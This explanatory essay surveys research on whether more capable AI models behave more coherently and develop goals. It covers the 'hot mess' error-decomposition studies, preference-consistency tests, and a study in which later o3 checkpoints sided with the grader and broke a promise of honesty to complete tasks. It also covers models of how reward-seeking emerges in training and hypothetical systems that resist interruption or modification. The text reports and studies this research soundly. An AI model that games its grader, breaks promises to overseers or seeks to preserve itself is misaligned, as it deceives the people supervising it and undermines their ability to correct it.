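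Short, closed tasks give a system little occasion to seek power. The apple sorter gives one of two answers for each photograph, and neither gives it more choices on the next. Chess offers useful means, such as keeping the queen, but they are useless outside the game. Acquiring useful means also takes time. Suppose making a tool takes ten steps and saves one step on every later job. In a task with three jobs, making the tool takes seven more steps than it saves, but over 1,000 jobs it saves a net 990. ARC-AGI-3 penalises such detours heavily because it scores systems on how few actions they take.

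Good behaviour on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the same system would behave in a long, open-ended job. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli wrote that trained agents weren't yet dangerous because they couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. That reassurance weakens as systems improve. If someone asks an efficient learner to run a warehouse for ten years, the request supplies both a goal and a long horizon. The system may then have a reason to secure its electricity supply and prevent interruptions, even if it previously had no goals of its own.

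## Do more capable AI models behave more coherently?

An AI system asked to run a warehouse for ten years has a reason to secure its electricity only if it pursues the task consistently. If it adopted a plan on Monday and undid it on Tuesday, it would secure very little. Researchers have begun to measure whether AI models behave more consistently as they become more capable, and there are reasons to expect either answer.

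The money-pump arguments suggest that more capable agents will be more coherent, because an inconsistent agent loses things it wants, and a capable one should learn to avoid this. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) instead proposed a "hot mess theory", in which coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

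His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that were ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and they may reflect that people know more about the inner conflicts of a company than about those of an insect.

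Even if the pattern is real, it offers little reassurance. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the argument also seems to need the premise that an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently than its victim. Humans harm beetles, even though humans are probably less coherent than beetles in this sense. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

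### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

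Error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would fail the same way each time, so its error would be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues compare failures to industrial accidents when the error is mostly variance.

One of their tests is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix a fault in real software and automatic checks then test the result. Suppose there are ten checks. If a model passes a check with probability p, its squared bias on that check is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to its failure rate of 1 − p. Averaging over the ten checks gives these results for three imaginary models.

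| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same check and passes the rest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Passes each check 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Passes each check 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The first two models make equally many mistakes, but only the first makes the same mistake every time.

Hägele and colleagues also used GPQA, a set of hard science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and questions about AI risk, including how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best.

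The clearest result is that models had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. Models might just be less consistent on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were correct about as often.

Long reasoning may still not be the cause of the incoherence, since a model that has gone off track may both reason for longer and give a strange answer. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more. For o4-mini on GPQA, averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. But averaging can't undo an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

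Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer mistakes on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend is noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out many steps reliably.

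These experiments measure capability by model size or by accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. Chollet would call that accuracy "skill" rather than "intelligence". It only loosely resembles universal intelligence, since it covers a few tasks that the researchers chose.

### Does variance show that a model has no goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the measurements don't support this. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The model counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that this is almost no evidence of what it would pursue. The same definition counts a rock as perfectly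 coherent.

The table shows the same problem. A model that goes from passing each check half the time to passing it 90% of the time becomes more reliable in the ordinary sense, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Bias is equally poor evidence of a goal. The post notes that the small networks in the bowl experiment were biased because they couldn't follow the algorithm, not because they had a different goal. Bias also depends on the tester's target. WorstFish's error is almost all bias if the target is winning at chess, but it has hardly any error if the target is losing.

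The post also disputes the emphasis on models that become less coherent as they get larger. In the Gemma 3 family, which the researchers also tested, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Part of the disagreement is theoretical. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, in which each step depends on the state that earlier steps produced, and that almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. The post replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Developers are now trying hard to train models that can pursue difficult tasks for a long time. The reply seems right, because training searches for useful behaviour rather than picking at random from all possible systems.

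In a reply below the post, written on their behalf, the researchers accept some of the criticism. They agree that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agree that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and promise revisions. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the later version uses "error-incoherence".

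The reply also mentions that the experiments didn't measure whether a model's errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. This matters more for power-seeking. Suppose a model misunderstands its instructions differently each time someone asks it to run a warehouse, but then consistently pursues its mistaken aim for ten years. Its failures across many attempts would be mostly variance, even though each attempt would be thoroughly goal-directed.

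A commenter on the post suggests that the opposing predictions concern different kinds of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Absolute coherence is the ability to direct many actions towards one task. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than it was with fewer than ten employees, but it can carry out far larger projects. If capability tends to raise absolute coherence and lower relative coherence, both predictions could be partly right.

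### Consistent answers about preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested something closer to coherence in the decision theorist's sense. They repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, using a model in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve:

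Probability of preferring A to B = Φ[(average utility of A − average utility of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)]

Φ converts the result into a probability. If tea has an average utility of 1 and coffee 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the number in brackets is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model should choose tea about 84% of the time.

They measured how decisive the answers were, how often three preferences formed a circle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted the answers. They also tested whether a gamble's utility matched the average utility of its possible results. On all these tests, models with higher MMLU scores tended to be more coherent. As in the hot mess experiments, capability here means skill at a fixed test, which doesn't closely resemble any of the three formal measures.

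Checking for circular preferences is a meaningful test, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. But a model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would produce none, and that wouldn't mean it cared about long descriptions. Forcing a choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences, because someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album still has to name one.

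Later work gives reasons to be cautious about such answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models state with the actions they select in described situations, and found that the two often don't match. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models more often chose high-utility outcomes when answering open-ended questions, but choosing an outcome in a conversation is very different from working to bring it about.

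These results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues. A model that chooses tea 84% of the time gives varying answers, but a single utility function can still describe its average preferences.

### Siding with the grader

A more direct way to look for a goal is to change what a model believes and see whether its actions change accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to test for one possible goal, pleasing the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

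Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does what the grader wants behave identically whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

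Gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the other party favours it

The documents have to mention both parties, because in early trials with documents that mentioned only one, models tended to assume that everyone else shared that party's preference. The researchers then checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

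They applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers. Choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

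| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise. For the late checkpoint, it multiplied the odds by nearly 70. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, so the difference came mainly from its becoming more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

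This kind of failure is much more consistent than those in the hot mess experiments. If honesty is the target and the model believes the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint's squared bias is 0.76 and its variance is 0.11. Variance therefore accounts for 13% of its error, compared with 60% for the early checkpoint. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers intended, and they worry that bias would dominate where such a mismatch exists.

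The measure covers only the situations tested, and a model might think about graders when coding but not in conversation. It also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

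The training in this study resembles Legg and Hutter's measure more than Chollet's, because it selects models for the reward they earn in many environments. But siding with the grader is not a measure of capability, because two checkpoints could earn the same reward and respond completely differently to the invented documents.

### Why varied training might produce a goal

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures responsible, which researchers have mostly debated qualitatively.

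Suppose training works like evolution, making each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward. If a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6, the overall average is 0.64. The share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader then rises to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.64, or 25%. If the model never thinks about the grader, training has no such attempts to reinforce.

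A trait can also spread without increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also spread. So the rise of reward-seeking in o3 doesn't by itself prove that reward-seeking helped the model get more reward.

Calculations of this kind can predict the results of real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gave it. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains in parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. The developers used the forecasts to reduce habits like unnecessary formatting.

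An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills, which are tricks that work in one environment:

Expected reward = P × reward-seeking skill + (1 − P) × local skill

Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they use a single environment, tricks that work only in that environment can be practiced up to 10,000 times. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each environment's tricks can be practiced only up to 100 times. In both cases, a habit of reasoning about what the grader will reward can benefit from all 10,000 attempts, provided it transfers perfectly between environments.

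The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

This depends on assumptions that the post itself calls unrealistic. Reward-seeking must give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that the two are independent, although a system that knows exactly what a grader wants may still need local skill to provide it. A commenter points out that arithmetic also works across many environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly strengthen general abilities, which serve whatever goal someone supplies.

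If the hypothesis is correct, broad competence and a lasting goal would tend to appear together because the same training produces both. Similarly, the delivery robot stored the post office as its destination because that destination stayed the same across 100 different towns. "Do what the grader rewards" could also stay the same across thousands of tasks while the details change. It would be the system's own goal if it kept guiding the system after a user asked for something else, as it seems to have done in the late o3 checkpoint.

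No definition of intelligence requires more capable models to behave more coherently. A large enough lookup table of actions could score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without representing a grader. A system could score highly on Chollet's measure by getting better at learning local skills, which would remove much of the advantage of seeking reward.

Even if training produces a goal, that goal needn't be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations that training could favour. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. A system that wanted its current traits to survive training might earn the same score, but it would also have a reason to care about what its developers do later.
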